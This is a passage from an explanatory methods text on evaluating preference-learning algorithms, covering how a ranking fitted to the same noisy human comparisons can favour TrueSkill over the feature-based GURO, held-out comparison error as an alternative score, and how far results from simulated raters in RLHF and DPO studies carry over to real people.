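### When the truth is itself an estimate

Experimenters who use real human comparisons but still want a ground truth to score against often fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the available comparisons and treat its ranking as correct. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) show in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* how this can make the worse algorithm look better.

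One paper compared two algorithms that choose which pairs of items people should compare. TrueSkill estimates a separate score for each item from its wins and losses. GURO, the paper's own method, predicts an item's score from its features, so a comparison of two images also informs the scores of similar ones. The data were 27,730 human comparisons of 100 versions of one photograph, each distorted to a different degree.

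Bergström and colleagues made only 1,000 of the 27,730 comparisons available to the algorithms. They then scored the algorithms' rankings against two estimates of the truth, one fitted to those 1,000 comparisons and the other to the full set. TrueSkill overtook GURO after about 350 comparisons when scored against the first estimate, but GURO ended closer to the second.

The first ground truth is a ranking fitted to the 1,000 labels, so it includes their noise. Suppose image A is clearer than image B, but B won two of their three comparisons by chance. If nothing else in the sample corrects this, the fitted ranking puts B first. An algorithm that scores each item from the same labels tends to repeat the error and get credit for it, while one that uses the images' features may correctly put A first and lose credit.

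With 1,000 comparisons, each image appears in 20 on average, which is typical of real datasets. In the same study, a set of political advertisements has about 20 comparisons per item, and a set of face photographs has about 36. On both sets, TrueSkill eventually overtook the feature-based methods when Bergström and colleagues scored the methods against a ranking fitted to all the comparisons. TrueSkill did not overtake them on the full set of distorted photographs, which has about 555 comparisons per image.

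A safer method is to set aside some comparisons before fitting anything and count how many the learned ranking predicts wrongly. Bergström and colleagues held back 10%. The error cannot reach zero, because people are inconsistent, but the score does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model, and an algorithm cannot improve it by reproducing noise in its own data. For the photographs, they also used the known amount of distortion as the truth and got similar results.

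### Failures, rankings and label counts

One simulated rater is enough to prove that an algorithm can fail. In the three-response example, DPO moves in the wrong direction whether or not any person has those preferences. Evidence from people is needed only to establish whether the failure happens in practice, as it did for overoptimisation. Finding no failure in simulation is much weaker evidence that the algorithm will work with people. Overoptimisation did not appear with GPT-4's consistent labels, and the harm from fine-tuning on preferred responses did not appear even with the noisy pool.

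A ranking of algorithms found with simulated raters holds for people if the raters resemble people in the ways that affect which algorithm does better. AlpacaFarm tuned its raters to match human data and compared methods that differed widely. *Uni-RLHF*'s scripted rater had no such tuning. Response times helped Kaufmann and colleagues' learner in simulation but not on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. Asking people directly whether their preference was slight or clear improved the benchmark score by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

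The number of labels needed is harder to predict because it depends on exactly how noisy people's choices are. A learner needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons of a pair if raters pick the better option 65% of the time instead of 75%. Both algorithms in a comparison might need more labels in roughly the same proportion, so their ranking would hold but the predicted number of labels would be far too low.

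Asghari and colleagues chose a simulated rater much larger than their learner so that the learner could not fully represent its choices, as may also be true of human choices. They argue that this makes their results more likely to carry over to people. The larger rater does make the test more realistic in this respect, but it still draws every label from the Bradley-Terry formula with one fixed reward. Their measured saving of more than ten times therefore applies to that rater. To estimate the saving with people, researchers would need to train both methods on human labels at several dataset sizes.
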